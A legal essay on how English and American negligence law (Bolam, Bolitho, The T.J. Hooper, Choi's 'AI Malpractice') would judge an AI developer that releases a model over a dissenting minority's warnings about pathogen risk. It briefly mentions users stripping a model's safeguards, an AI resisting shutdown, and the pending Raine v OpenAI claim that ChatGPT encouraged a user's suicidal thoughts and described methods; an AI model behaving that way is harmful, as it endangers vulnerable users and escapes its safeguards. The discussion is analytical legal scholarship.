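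The logic of an expert's opinion matters most by far. The judge should check the opinion for internal consistency and compare it with the rest of the evidence. Green complains that experts far too often base their reports on assumptions and fail to revisit them when the trial shows they are wrong. An excellent witness can therefore still give an illogical opinion. This would be important in a case about AI, where the developer could call highly distinguished experts and the families would have to challenge their opinions rather than their credentials.

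Mulheron (2010), in *Trumping Bolam*, goes through the cases after *Bolitho* to see when courts found expert opinion indefensible. Sometimes the experts had overlooked a clear precaution. In *Burne v A* (2006), a child had a tube draining fluid from his brain, and a blockage could kill him. His GP asked open questions and diagnosed an upper respiratory infection, which affects the nose and throat, instead of asking directly about headaches and vomiting. The tube was blocked, and the child suffered brain damage. (The Court of Appeal ordered a retrial, because nobody had asked the experts to defend the logic of what they were saying.)

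In other cases the experts had weighed the risks badly. Staff in *Reynolds v North Tyneside* (2002) did not examine a woman in labour internally because they feared infection, and her child was starved of oxygen during the birth. The risk of infection was too small to justify skipping the examination. *Marriott v West Midlands* (1999) concerned a man who still had headaches and no appetite eight days after a fall. His GP left him at home and told his wife to telephone if he got worse, and he ended up paralysed. An expert called the GP's decision reasonable, but the courts disagreed because missing a brain injury would be catastrophic and a hospital could easily have scanned him.

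*Marriott* is probably the medical case that would help the families most, because the court relied on the size of the possible harm and how easily the doctor could have checked for it. But Mulheron lists fourteen cases in which the judge examined how the experts had weighed risks and benefits and found no breach, and only about half a dozen in which the judge found one. Her lists are illustrative, but they suggest that judges who examine an opinion closely still usually accept it.

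In *Calver v Westwood Veterinary Group* (2000), two vets disagreed about the treatment of a mare. One simply practised more defensively than the other. Both approaches had logical support, so the Court of Appeal found no negligence. Much of the disagreement about AI may be of this kind, since two specialists who agree about the evidence can still differ over how cautious to be. *Calver* suggests that a court should not call the bolder one illogical.

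Courts have recently ruled both ways. In *Ebanks-Blake v Calder*, decided in December 2025, a former footballer sued a surgeon over keyhole surgery on a joint (arthroscopy). Quarterly Medical Law Review describes the surgeon as pre-eminent in his field, and a renowned professor defended the decision to operate. Mrs Justice Lambert still found for the footballer, applying *Bolitho*.

In the other recent case that a patient won, the defence depended on a single weak reason. TG Chambers' *The importance of medical investigations and medico legal impartiality* (2026) discusses *Hodgson v Hammond* (2025), in which a GP had not examined a woman with pelvic inflammatory disease. His expert said that responsible GPs would not have examined her either, because they would have believed that the disease was resolving. According to Mondaq's *Hobson v Hammond and another 2025*, which spells her name differently,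 the judge found that the GP had no basis for that belief. She held that he was negligent under *Bolam* alone, and that his expert's defence was also illogical.

A hospital won *LXLP v St George's* (2026) although its staff had departed from its local guidance on giving penicillin to women who carry group B streptococcus, a bacterium that can infect newborns. National guidance did not support the local rule. Exchange Chambers' *The Causation Trap in Clinical Negligence* explains that the judge treated the local guidance as evidence and accepted that a responsible and logical body of opinion supported the staff. Coates-Walker (2026) concludes in *LXLP* that lawyers should not treat guidance or medical literature as settling a case. Presumably, a court could also find an AI company's decision defensible even if it broke the company's published safety policy, though the breach would look bad.

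### When the experts disagree about a fact

The discussion so far assumes that the experts disagree about what to do. English courts proceed differently when experts disagree about what is true. In the Court of Appeal case *Penney & Ors v East Kent Health Authority* (1999), a hospital's screeners had passed three women's cervical smears as negative. All three women developed cancer, and their treatment included a hysterectomy. The five pathologists who testified were all distinguished and honest, but they disagreed about what some of the slides showed and whether a careful screener could have passed them.

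The court separated three questions: what was on the slide, whether a careful screener could have missed it, and whether a competent screener who saw it could have called the slide negative. The *Bolam* test does not apply to the first question. A judge has to find the facts on the balance of probabilities, even when good experts disagree about them. The court cited *Loveday v Renton*, a case about whether whooping cough vaccine could cause permanent brain damage in young children. Medical opinion was deeply divided, and the judge held that he had to test the grounds for each expert's belief and could not settle the question just because a respectable body of medical opinion accepted the link.

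The health authority in *Penney* also lost because its experts' position was illogical. One of them, Dr Hudson, had agreed that a screener should send a slide for checking unless absolutely confident that it was normal. Mrs Penney's slide had groups of abnormal cells that no screener could confidently have called harmless, so the experts could not consistently accept Dr Hudson's rule and defend the negative report. The court added that wrongly reporting a slide as normal could lead to a woman's death, whereas wrongly querying one usually meant some anxiety and a repeat test. It ruled against the authority even though everyone knew that screening could never be perfect, and national standards at the time allowed for missing 5% to 15% of abnormal smears.

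If a developer's witnesses agreed that nobody should release a model without confidently excluding a particular danger, and then defended a release made without doing so, they would be in Dr Hudson's position. The hospital in *LXLP* avoided liability because its experts could defend a departure from its written rule, whereas in *Penney* the experts themselves had endorsed the rule in court.

Some judges think that *Bolam* should not apply where a specialist only has to recognise what is there. In *Muller v King's College Hospital* (2017), a pathologist mistook a malignant melanoma for a harmless ulcer. Penningtons Law's *Clinical negligence claims* reports that Mr Justice Kerr thought such a case involves no weighing of risks and benefits, and that experts who disagree about it cannot both be right. He would have left the decision to the court, but *Penney* required him to apply *Bolam* and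 *Bolitho*, which he did "with regret". According to Exchange Chambers' *A review of recent clinical negligence cases*, the patient still won because the judge found the opinion of the hospital's expert, who had used the wrong legal test, indefensible for that reason.

The judge in *Brady v Southend* (2020) had similar doubts and also followed *Penney*. Radiologists had misread a patient's scans, reporting dead tissue in the abdomen instead of an infection. 1 QMLR's *Brady v Southend University Hospital NHS Foundation Trust [2020] EWHC 158 (QB)* (2020) recounts that the judge found the reports wrong but not negligent, since the first radiologist had a proper basis for the diagnosis and the second had recommended further investigation and talked to the surgeon. The commentary expresses hope that an appeal court will reconsider the rule, since *Penney* followed *Bolam* on this point only because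 both sides' lawyers had agreed to it.

The dispute over AI contains both kinds of disagreement. The majority and the minority cannot both be right about the size of the risk, so their dispute resembles the one in *Muller*. But nobody can check after a disaster how likely it was, as a pathologist can re-examine a slide. A court could more easily make findings about the model itself, such as whether it could, when released, guide a beginner through making a pathogen. The developer could not settle that question merely by calling a responsible body of specialists who thought the model lacked the ability. The court would then have to decide, without hindsight, whether a competent developer should have discovered the ability and whether releasing the model was defensible. *Bolam* and *Bolitho* would govern those two questions, if they apply to AI developers at all.

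### Two versions of the developer's reasoning

Imagine first that the developer wrote a careful memorandum before the release, in which it estimated the risk at one in 10,000 and explained the figure. The minority's estimate is 200 times higher, mainly because its members expect users to strip out the model's safeguards. The developer therefore removed the safeguards itself and found that the model was still of little use to an attacker. It also considered the further tests, and concluded that removing a quarter of the risk was not worth their price and the delay to a useful product. It decided to release the model, and specialists from the 70% testify that they would have done the same for the same reasons.

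An English court applying *Bolitho* would almost certainly accept that opinion, because the developer's specialists have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a defensible conclusion. The 30% might testify that the experiment was too small, and the judge might privately agree and wish the company had waited. Hutchison felt much the same about Patrick Bolitho's doctors. But the number of people who disagree with the specialists' conclusion does not make it illogical.

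In the other version, the only reason given in the memorandum is that two rivals would release their models without the tests anyway. The solicitors in *Edward Wong* could have said the same about nearly every firm in Hong Kong. The memorandum includes no estimate of the danger, no answer to the minority, and no explanation of why the tests are not worth running. If the developer's witnesses had nothing to add, a judge could reject their opinion without deciding whether the minority's figure was right.

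The witnesses could develop the point about rivals into a proper argument. They might argue that rivals' models would enable the same attack on the same day, so testing this one would save nobody, or that a delay would let a more reckless company take the market. Either claim compares the danger of releasing with the danger of waiting, as *Bolitho* requires, but the witnesses would need evidence for it. A rival's model may have quite different faults, and its release does not make the developer's own model safer.

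A developer with a one-line memorandum might also win at trial. *Bolitho* tests the opinion that the experts defend in court, even if the defendant did not reason that way at the time. Dr Horn never had to decide about intubation, because she did not come when the sister called, and the health authority won on Dr Dinwiddie's reasoning. If specialists from the 70% could give the careful version of the reasoning in court, the company might win despite its own carelessness. This is a serious weakness in the test as a constraint on how companies make decisions.

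The minority's best chance is therefore a specific argument that the other side cannot answer. Its members might have published an experiment in which beginners used an earlier model to plan an attack. If the developer's witnesses accepted that the experiment was sound but could not explain why the new model would be different, their confidence would have no more basis than the GP's belief in *Hodgson* that his patient was getting better. In *JBX v Frimley Health* (2026), a dispute about damages, the High Court similarly rejected a medical witness's evidence because he had not considered what others in the field thought, according to Burges Salmon's *Expert witness view rejected due to failure to consider the range of opinions*.

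A court would not always reject an opinion because an objection to it went unanswered. Critics of a large project can raise objections faster than anyone can answer them, and a court should consider only those that would change the conclusion if they were right. Once the witnesses have given a logical answer, the judge must accept it as sufficient, even if the critics' reply seems better. A judge who rejects an opinion must explain why. In *Glicksman v Redbridge*, another of Mulheron's cases, the Court of Appeal set aside a finding against a surgeon because the trial judge had not given a reasoned rebuttal of the experts.

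In *Ministry of Justice v Carter* (2010), the Court of Appeal considered a trial judge's simpler argument for rejecting professional opinion. A prisoner, Cheryl Carter, complained to three prison doctors of a lump in her breast. The third examined her carefully, found nothing and did not refer her to a specialist. Carter turned out to have cancer. The trial judge found the doctor negligent because he thought that a lump might be very serious and that a routine referral was easy to arrange. He relied on *Morris v West Hartlepool*, a 1956 case about a seaman who fell into an unfenced hold. Grain ships commonly left such holds open at sea, but the danger was obvious and the owners could easily have removed it.

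The Court of Appeal reversed the decision, with regret, because one expert had said that some reasonable GPs would not have referred Carter, and the judge had never found that opinion illogical. Lord Justice Leveson explained that a judge can set the standard directly in a case about an employer's safety precautions, such as a fence around a hatch. A referral takes clinical judgement and adds to the load on specialist clinics, so the judge has to apply *Bolam* and *Bolitho*. The families would much rather have their case treated like the seaman's, because they could then ask the judge to compare the danger with the cost of the tests without first proving that 70% of the field was being illogical.

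## Whether AI developers are judged by their industry's practice

In *Carter*, Lord Justice Leveson distinguished fencing a ship's hatch from referring a patient, and a court could treat an AI developer's work like either one. If it treats testing a model like fencing the hatch, the 70% of specialists who support the developer in the release example are only witnesses, and the court is free to disagree with them.

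### Custom as the answer, or as evidence

Under customary care, a defendant meets the standard by doing what the profession does, and the court does not ask whether the profession does enough. *Bolam* is close to this standard, with *Bolitho* as an exception for practices that nobody can logically defend. Most businesses instead owe reasonable care, the ordinary negligence standard. Courts applying it treat common practice as evidence of what a careful person would do, but decide for themselves whether the defendant was careful enough.

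The best-known American authority on reasonable care is *The T.J. Hooper*, a federal appeal from 1932. In March 1928 two tugs were towing barges of coal up the coast from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. The weather was fair when they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered, at about midnight on the 8th. By noon the next day it was blowing a gale, and the last barge in each tow later sank off New Jersey. Neither tug had a proper radio receiver. With one, its master would have heard the forecast and taken shelter. The trial judge found the tugs unseaworthy for that reason, as Hand (1932) recounts in the opinion upholding the decision. (The barges were unseaworthy too. Both leaked, and their pumps failed.)

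Many tug owners did without radios, though some carried them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice is usually prudent but never defines prudence, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new equipment. He thought a court could find that the owners who carried radios were right and the others too lax.

American law rarely comes closer than that to letting a minority bind a majority. But the owners Hand had in mind had bought radios and used them at sea, which showed that a radio worked on a tug and that a tug owner could afford one. The 30% in the release example have only given an estimate. If one of the two rivals had run the 90 days of tests before its own release, the families would have a much stronger argument under *The T.J. Hooper* than a survey gives them.

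### Why doctors received a different rule

In the early twentieth century, American doctors were under the same rule as tug owners. *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care* (Peters, 2024) describes how they gained the privilege of setting their own standard as their social status rose. Courts and scholars defended this privilege partly because they thought lay jurors could not judge medical treatment, and partly because they trusted doctors to put their patients' interests ahead of their own income.

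In *Rossell v. Volkswagen* (1985), the Arizona Supreme Court relied on trust to explain why doctors may set their own standard and car engineers may not. It expected doctors to act "with primary regard to the protection of the public" rather than for profit. By that reasoning, an AI developer should be treated like Volkswagen, because it sells a product in a competitive market and most of the people a catastrophe would kill are not its customers. The argument about jurors' ignorance also applies to AI, since jurors know no more about testing a model for dangerous abilities than about spinal surgery. But jurors know little about car design either, and courts let them judge it.

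American courts have also been moving away from judging doctors by their profession's customs. Peters counts twelve states and other jurisdictions that had expressly rejected reliance on medical custom by 2000, and nine more that had endorsed a "reasonable physician" standard. The Supreme Court of Wyoming reasoned that a doctor cannot excuse negligence by showing that others are negligent in the same way. Other states have kept the older rule. In 2017 Wisconsin's highest court affirmed a decision that customary care need not be scientifically tested or proven effective.

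In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law. Restatements summarise the law and sometimes try to improve it, and courts often follow them though they do not have to. The restatement defines reasonable medical care as the care, skill and knowledge "regarded as competent among similar medical providers", as quoted in Healthcare Perspectives Blog's *A new standard of care for medical liability* (2025). Customary practice informs this standard but does not determine it, according to UNLV's teaching page *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*.

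Doctors don't always provide the care they regard as competent. Peters notes that fifteen years after a major study showed that rigorous control of blood sugar reduced long-term complications, only one diabetic patient in four was getting the recommended number of tests a year. Under pure custom, a doctor who skipped the tests could defend the omission as common practice. Under the restatement, colleagues could testify that competent care includes the tests, even if they often failed to order them themselves.

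Peters's example of the radical mastectomy is weaker. Cancer specialists were once so sure of this disfiguring operation, which turned out to be worthless, that they held up clinical trials of it for decades. Peters blames custom, but the specialists did regard the operation as competent care, so its critics would probably have lost under the restatement too. The restatement's test is useful when a profession falls short of its own beliefs, but much less so when those beliefs are mistaken.

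Peters advised the restatement's drafters and strongly supports their definition. In *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice*, Aaron, Robertson and King (2025) expect states to adopt the definition at different times and to different degrees. They warn doctors that many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

The restatement covers only medicine, but it weakens the argument that AI developers should be judged by customary care because doctors are. If a court applied the new test to AI, it would ask specialists whether releasing the model without the 90 days of tests was competent work. Some engineers at the two rival companies might say that it was not, and that their own employers also test too little. Under customary care, that answer would hardly help the families, because the engineers would be conceding that the developer followed industry practice.

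### Choi's three conditions for a profession

Bryan Choi does not think that deference to doctors ever depended on trust. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, points out that American courts developed the professional's rule when medicine and law had little prestige and a great deal of infighting. Licences, degrees and codes of ethics do not make an occupation a profession in the legal sense either. On Choi's account it has to meet three conditions, all of which concern the work itself:

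- Practitioners have to use considerable judgment, because the science is uncertain.
- Bad outcomes are endemic, because that uncertainty defeats even competent people.
- The service is vital to society even though some outcomes are bad.

Medicine shows how the conditions work together. Even the most skilful doctors lose some patients, and jurors who see only the patient who died will find fault too readily. If lawsuits drove doctors out of practice, everybody would be worse off. Courts therefore ask only whether the doctor followed the customs of the profession. Courts can also withdraw this deference to custom, and Choi notes that they now second-guess architects and engineers under the ordinary standard of reasonable care.

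Choi assesses whether AI work involves enough judgment by comparing it with conventional programming. A program can fail at any point on any of the paths through its code, and nobody can test them all. An AI developer chooses a network structure, a learning algorithm and some settings, and training then fits the model to the data. No theory predicts which settings will work best, so experts use trial and error, but they mostly stay within a fairly narrow range. They can also test the finished model on data held back from training. Choi expects AI experts to agree on common standards more easily than programmers have, and concludes that AI work involves enough judgment for now, though less clearly than programming does.

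Choi finds the condition about bad outcomes easier to establish. A model at best approximates the world, so even competent developers cannot prevent all of its errors.

Choi doubted in 2024 that AI was a vital service, because it mostly enhanced existing services and people would not have suffered without it as they would without doctors. Leading researchers had also warned that AI might threaten human existence. Choi asked whether the law should let an occupation govern itself when many of its most prominent leaders believe it cannot. In this unusual use of expert dissent, the warnings count against giving developers the shield at all, and a court would not have to decide whether they are right.

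Choi models near-term AI liability on early aviation. In 1938 the American Law Institute classed flying as ultrahazardous because pilots could not reliably control aircraft, crashes did serious harm, and air travel was neither common nor essential. Operators therefore paid for crash damage whether or not they had been careless. Choi recommends the same strict liability for AI until society depends on it. After that, courts would apply a customary care standard where experts cannot agree and a reasonable care standard where they can.

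### Whether the conditions hold in late 2026

The argument about judgment has probably become stronger, for reasons that Choi partly anticipated. Many of the article's examples are image classifiers, whose errors anyone can count. A frontier developer must judge whether a general-purpose model could help someone make a pathogen, and whether its own tests would reveal that. Choi acknowledges that checking a model's novel outputs is much harder and more expensive than counting errors, and that systems often do worse in the real world than in tests. In the release example, the specialists' estimates differ by a factor of 200, so the field does not seem to be converging on a standard.

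However, only part of a release decision calls for that kind of expertise. Managers decide whether the tests are worth $100 million and a delayed release. A court could accept that AI engineers exercise professional judgment and still hold their employer to a standard of reasonable care.

Bad outcomes occur regularly in ordinary uses of AI. In *Raine v OpenAI*, a pending California case, the claimants say that ChatGPT encouraged a young man's suicidal thoughts and told him about methods, while OpenAI replies that ChatGPT urged him more than a hundred times to contact crisis services. A model that talks to enormous numbers of people will sometimes fail one of them, and a jury that sees only that conversation may judge the developer too harshly.

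This reasoning fits catastrophes much less well, because it assumes losses that are regular and that society can bear, like the deaths of some very ill patients in good hospitals. Nobody would call 10,000 deaths a normal result of competent work. Delaying a release also differs from turning away every risky patient, because the developer's users usually still have the existing models, while the surgeon's patients go untreated.

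The position on vital services has changed most since Choi wrote. 5RB's *‘Liability for AI Harms’ Legal Statement published* describes generative AI as widely used in many areas of life. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks that an English professional could sometimes be negligent for failing to use AI. According to A&O Shearman, one of its examples is a radiologist who does not use a system that could have detected a cancer. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, reports another, a solicitor who does not suggest an AI tool to a client with a huge number of documents to review. Professionals never faced that risk for failing to use early aircraft. But society can need AI without needing one company's next model 90 days sooner.

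Under Choi's scheme, an activity that is common or essential but still dangerous and hard to control should move from strict liability to customary care. If AI has become a vital service, developers would get more deference as their models became more useful, even if the models became no safer. That seems wrong for catastrophic risk. The risk of hindsight bias among jurors is a good reason to tell them to judge the decision by what the developer knew at the time, but a much weaker reason to stop them from asking whether the whole industry tests too little.

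An American court choosing a standard today would probably apply ordinary reasonable care, and it could cite *Rossell* to explain why developers should be treated like other manufacturers. The 70% would still be useful witnesses for the developer, but the developer could not use the respectable minority or two schools rules as a defence.

### *Adams v Rhymney Valley* and the defendant who never weighed the risk

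English courts apply *Bolam* well beyond medicine, and the defendant does not have to be a professional. The Court of Appeal used it in July 2000 to judge a local council's choice of windows.

In 1989 Rhymney Valley District Council in Wales replaced the windows in a terrace of old colliery houses, as part of a refurbishment of 9,000 homes. The new windows had toughened double glazing and handles that locked with a removable key. William Adams and his wife moved into one of the houses in 1991 with three children, aged seven, four and three. They locked the large windows to keep the children from falling out and burglars from getting in, and hung the keys downstairs. One night that October the staircase caught fire. Mrs Adams could not open the bedroom window. She finally smashed the glass but fell through the opening to the ground, and all three children died.

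The council could have chosen handles that opened with a button. Building, a trade magazine, reports that a member of the housing staff picked the windows without consulting the fire service, the police or the British Standards. At the trial, a fire officer and two other experts criticised removable keys, but an architect, an engineer and a surveyor thought it best for windows of that size to lock if small children were around. The judge found that any competent designer of the time could have made the same choice, and the parents lost.

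They also lost their appeal, by two judges to one. Law Gazette's *Landlord and tenant* reports that the majority allowed the council to rely on *Bolam*, even though it lacked a professional's qualifications and had not gone through a professional's reasoning. Skilled and careful people had made the same decision in most cases around the country, so it did not matter that the council had consulted nobody. Building Law Monthly's *No Negligence in Design of Windows* says more generally that failing to survey professional opinion before choosing is not negligent in itself.

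Lord Justice Sedley dissented. Nobody at the council had considered whether a removable key might trap people in an emergency, or compared it with a button. Sedley thought the designer was negligent in not taking proper advice and so losing the chance to choose between the two.

The majority's view makes practical sense. A careful landlord might have taken advice and still installed the same windows, since half of the experts at the trial would have recommended them, and the family would have been no safer. But Sedley's objection is hard to answer in principle. *Bolam* protects professional judgment, yet the council escaped liability without exercising any, because other people had thought about the question it ignored.

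*Adams* goes further than *Bolitho*, because Dr Horn never had a choice to make, while the council made an uninformed one. It is therefore good authority for a developer whose memorandum contains only the point about its rivals, or for one that wrote no memorandum. If specialists from the 70% testify that skilled and careful people would have released the model, the developer's failure to ask them beforehand is not a breach in itself. Under Sedley's approach it could be a breach, and a developer that had never listened to the dissenters would have serious difficulty defending itself.

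The families could distinguish *Adams* from their own case in two ways. First, lockable windows were common in British houses, so people had long experience of how they worked, whereas nobody has experience of a model that is about to be released. Second, the council was weighing one danger to a household against others it faced, since a child can fall from a window that opens easily and a burglar can get in through it. The developer's main reasons for skipping the tests, by contrast, are cost and competition, and strangers bear most of the danger.

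*Bolam* does not cover everything a skilled organisation does, either. In *Buck v Nottinghamshire Healthcare NHS Trust* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that it does not determine whether a hospital has breached its duty to its own staff, so a hospital can be held to a different standard towards its nurses than towards its patients. An English judge who treated the release of a dangerous model as a question of industrial safety could use that distinction to set the standard directly.

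### What the UK taskforce expects of developers

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is stricter with companies that make narrowly targeted applications than with those that make foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* reports that a developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable for careless work. For example, a company that makes software for reading medical scans may owe the patient a duty if it should have known that the software would make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to spot.

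A foundation model developer's duty depends much more on the use that caused the harm. Mandagere understands the panel to mean that such a developer may owe a duty when a foreseeable use causes foreseeable harm. It may also owe a duty because it created a "source of danger" that somebody else then misused. According to A&O Shearman, the panel thinks it "not impossible" that a court would hold a developer responsible if it released a model without suitable safeguards, knowing the model could cause certain harms. The panel expects such cases to be rare, especially for general-purpose systems.

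The firm thinks courts may be readier to extend this idea than the panel suggests. It cites *Begum v Maran* (2021), in which a shipbroker sold a ship for scrap knowing it would probably go to a yard in Bangladesh, where working practices were dangerous. The Court of Appeal considered it at least arguable that the broker owed a duty of care. The bereaved families would make a similar argument about a developer that knew what its model could do. But the model endangers almost anybody, not just the workers in a shipbreaking yard, and A&O Shearman warns that English judges are very reluctant to recognise a duty to an indeterminate class of people.

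A developer may also take on a duty by its own conduct, for example by releasing updates to address risks it has found. A&O Shearman admits that this seems perverse, because it rewards a company for leaving its product alone. But it expects the pressure to fix known faults to be stronger, since a company that fails to do so is more likely to face a claim and to lose it.

If a developer owes a duty, the taskforce asks what a reasonable person in the developer's position would have done. For professionals, it uses the *Bolam* test. The professionals Pinsent Masons lists from the statement are doctors, lawyers, auditors and architects, who use AI in their work but do not build it. A developer that wanted to rely on *Bolam* would have to persuade a court to extend the test to developers, and *Adams* would be its best authority.

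Developers often cannot explain how a trained model arrives at its answers. According to Mandagere, the panel expects courts to look instead at the data that went into the model and how the developer tested its output. A claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have struggled to predict how the system would go wrong. Dissenters can make that defence harder to make out if they have published a specific account of a failure, such as how users could strip out a model's safeguards, rather than a general warning that AI may be catastrophic.

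### Technical standards as evidence

Developers would like a clearer test than what a reasonable company would have done, but early AI standards are unlikely to provide a safe harbour unless a legislature gives them that effect. A safe harbour is a rule that a defendant who complies with a given standard cannot be liable. According to Mandagere, the taskforce calls industry guidance and expert evidence a "useful yardstick", so a judge can measure a developer against them and still reach a different conclusion. Bristows' *Can AI be sued*, which discusses the draft of January 2026, lists guidance, expert evidence, data quality, testing and safeguards as things courts would consider.

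The American argument against a safe harbour comes from *The T.J. Hooper*. A voluntary standard that an industry helped to write records what the industry is prepared to do. If a court can find that a whole trade has been too slow to adopt precautions, it can also find that the trade's standards are out of date. AI standards are especially open to that criticism because models change faster than committees can write standards.

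The standards are also vague. When Choi wrote, the leading American standard was the AI Risk Management Framework, in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, invites companies to assess their own risks. The agency describes the framework as neither a checklist nor an ordered set of steps, and had not yet evaluated whether it works. A developer can show that it took such a framework seriously, but can hardly prove that it complied. The European Union's AI Act imposes binding obligations, but Choi notes that it left the details to private standards bodies, which had not yet worked them out in 2024.

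Standards would matter far more if American courts treated AI developers as professionals. Choi observes that the law would then enforce the AI community's customs, so an agreed written standard would be very good evidence of them. A developer that followed the standard would almost have a safe harbour. Without professional status, codes of AI ethics have no legal force until someone makes them legal duties.

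Suppose the developer in the release example followed every recommendation in a voluntary standard that does not mention the 90 days of tests. Under reasonable care, its compliance would be good evidence that it took safety seriously. The families would ask why the committee that wrote the standard left the tests out. Standards bodies usually work by consensus, so a precaution that only 30% of specialists want may take years to get into a standard, whether or not it is a good idea. If the committee had considered the tests and rejected them for stated reasons, the developer could present those reasons to the court. If the committee had never discussed them, the standard would do very little to help the court decide whether a careful company would have run them.

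## Which dissenting experts count

In the release example, the 30% are qualified specialists by assumption. In a real case, the developer's lawyers would dispute this, saying that the critics have never trained a large model or that they earn their living by raising alarm. The families would reply that many of the developer's supporters work for AI companies. A court would have to decide which critics to take seriously before it could decide what their warning required of the developer.

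No English or American court has set a test for which dissenting experts should constrain a developer's decision. In *De Freitas*, eleven surgeons were enough to protect a defendant who agreed with them. A minority should have to meet a higher standard to constrain someone who disagrees with it, because otherwise any eleven specialists could veto a decision. The existing cases suggest examining the dissenters' competence, reasons, independence and numbers.

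### Competence and reasons

For a risk that nobody has observed, an expert is best defined as someone whose training or work equips them to judge at least one step on the way to the harm, and who is giving an opinion about that step. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, so nobody can be an expert on one in the way that a surgeon who has seen spinal operations succeed and fail is an expert on those operations. But people can be experts on individual steps, such as how a model behaves once users remove its safeguards, or how hard it is to grow and spread a pathogen. A virologist can judge whether a model's instructions for making a virus would work, but has no special authority on whether an AI system would resist being switched off.

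Researchers who survey AI experts use looser definitions. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) invited people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals, so a specialist in image recognition who had never thought about biological weapons could qualify. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) required either two years in a relevant job, for example at an AI laboratory or a policy think tank, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. A policy adviser could meet that requirement without ever having trained a model.

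Which dissenters count depends on how "expert" is defined. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Those who knew least about the basic concepts of AI safety were the least worried. Ignorance may make people complacent, or perhaps only worried people learn the concepts. The survey does not show which explanation is correct, so it gives a court no reason to disregard either group.

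Dissenters must also explain how the decision would lead to the harm, in enough detail that someone could show the explanation is wrong. A developer can check a claim that users could strip out the model's safeguards in an afternoon, and that the model would then correct a beginner's mistakes in growing a particular pathogen, but it can do very little with a warning that advanced AI may end badly. Under *Bolitho*, a defendant's experts must have a logical basis for their opinion, and it would be odd to ask less of experts who want to constrain a developer. On this approach, a minority is respectable if its members have exposed their reasons to criticism and answered the best objections, whatever their titles.

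### Independence and numbers

Experts can lack independence because they have a stake in the answer or because they all got it from the same source. Three teams that reached similar results by different methods provide better evidence than forty specialists who took their estimate from one paper, because the forty are repeating a single argument.

English law sets no minimum number, and Pennsylvania law refers to a "considerable number" without giving a figure. A minority that wants to constrain others could sensibly be called "substantial" if too many people hold its view, after working on it separately, for a court to attribute it to one person's eccentricity or one institution's habits. Beyond that point, a larger number should add little, because organisers can collect signatures quickly. A fixed percentage would only start an argument about whom to count.

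### Black holes in court

Courts have already dealt with a small scientific minority that predicted the end of the world. When CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, first switched on its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, some people feared that its collisions would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish journalist, sued the US government in March of that year. Zyga (2010), in *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*, reports that they lost because they had not shown a "credible threat of harm" and because the US government did not control the collider.

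A German woman took a similar complaint as far as her country's Federal Constitutional Court. On 18 February 2010, the court held it inadmissible because she had not substantiated it (BVerfG, 2010). She had to set out at least a conceivable chain of events from the experiments to the disaster, however large the disaster, and a general distrust of physicists' theories was not enough. According to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the court said that she could not give "a coherent account of how her fears would come about", and that overwhelming scientific opinion saw no danger.

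Neither court had to choose between two bodies of physicists. The law professor Eric Johnson considers that choice in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) and pities the judge who has to make it. He points out that the most relevant evidence would be inside a black hole, where nobody can observe it. An AI model is much easier to examine. A court can't observe the catastrophe in advance, but experts can test whether the model has the abilities that the catastrophe would require.

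A judge could have noticed a weakness in the physicists' reassurances without understanding the physics, because their argument for safety had changed. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that in 1999, during an earlier scare about an American collider, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future would be powerful enough to make a black hole. Later theories suggested that the new machine might. Physicists then argued that any such black hole would evaporate at once, and that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without harm. The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga replied in a paper that nobody could rule out the danger.

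When a majority changes its reasons but keeps its conclusion, an outsider may wonder whether the conclusion came first. But scientists also replace weak arguments with better ones, and the argument from cosmic rays was a good one because it did not depend on the disputed theory. AI developers have no comparable argument, because frontier models have no natural counterpart with a safety record of billions of years.

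Plaga meets the tests of competence and reasons far better than the people who went to court. He worked in a relevant science and described a mechanism that other physicists could attack, but almost no other qualified expert shared his view. The collider's defenders were not fully independent, since CERN both issued the safety reports and wanted to run the machine. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* reports that an administrative court in Münster nevertheless relied on CERN's 2003 and 2008 reports when it rejected the German complaint. Judges will apparently accept an interested party's science if hardly anyone qualified contradicts it, but that condition does not hold in AI.

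The critics got one sympathetic hearing. According to the opinion site OpEdNews, a judge in Cologne listened for three hours to a debate between the chief German critic and two scientists for CERN, then suggested that the government hold a conference on the collider's safety. He did not suggest that CERN stop. A judge may think a minority is probably wrong and still want someone to answer its arguments.

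### Hormones in beef

A World Trade Organization (WTO) ruling was more favorable to minority scientific opinion. The European Communities had banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada complained that the ban was an unlawful trade barrier. WTO rules require governments to base food-safety measures on a risk assessment. The panel that first heard the case thought the assessment's conclusion had to agree with mainstream scientific opinion.

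The WTO's Appellate Body disagreed in *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998). It accepted that responsible governments usually follow mainstream opinion, but held that they may act in good faith on a divergent one from "qualified and respected sources". It considered this especially reasonable when the risk is life-threatening and people perceive a clear and imminent threat to public health.

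The Europeans still lost, because their studies looked at the hormones in general and did not assess residues in the meat of treated cattle. George Lucier, a scientist who had advised the panel, thought the residues would cause a small number of cancers. Although Lucier was qualified and respected, the Appellate Body found his opinion insufficient because it did not rest on his own research into those residues. A famous computer scientist who warned about a particular model without testing it could face the same objection.

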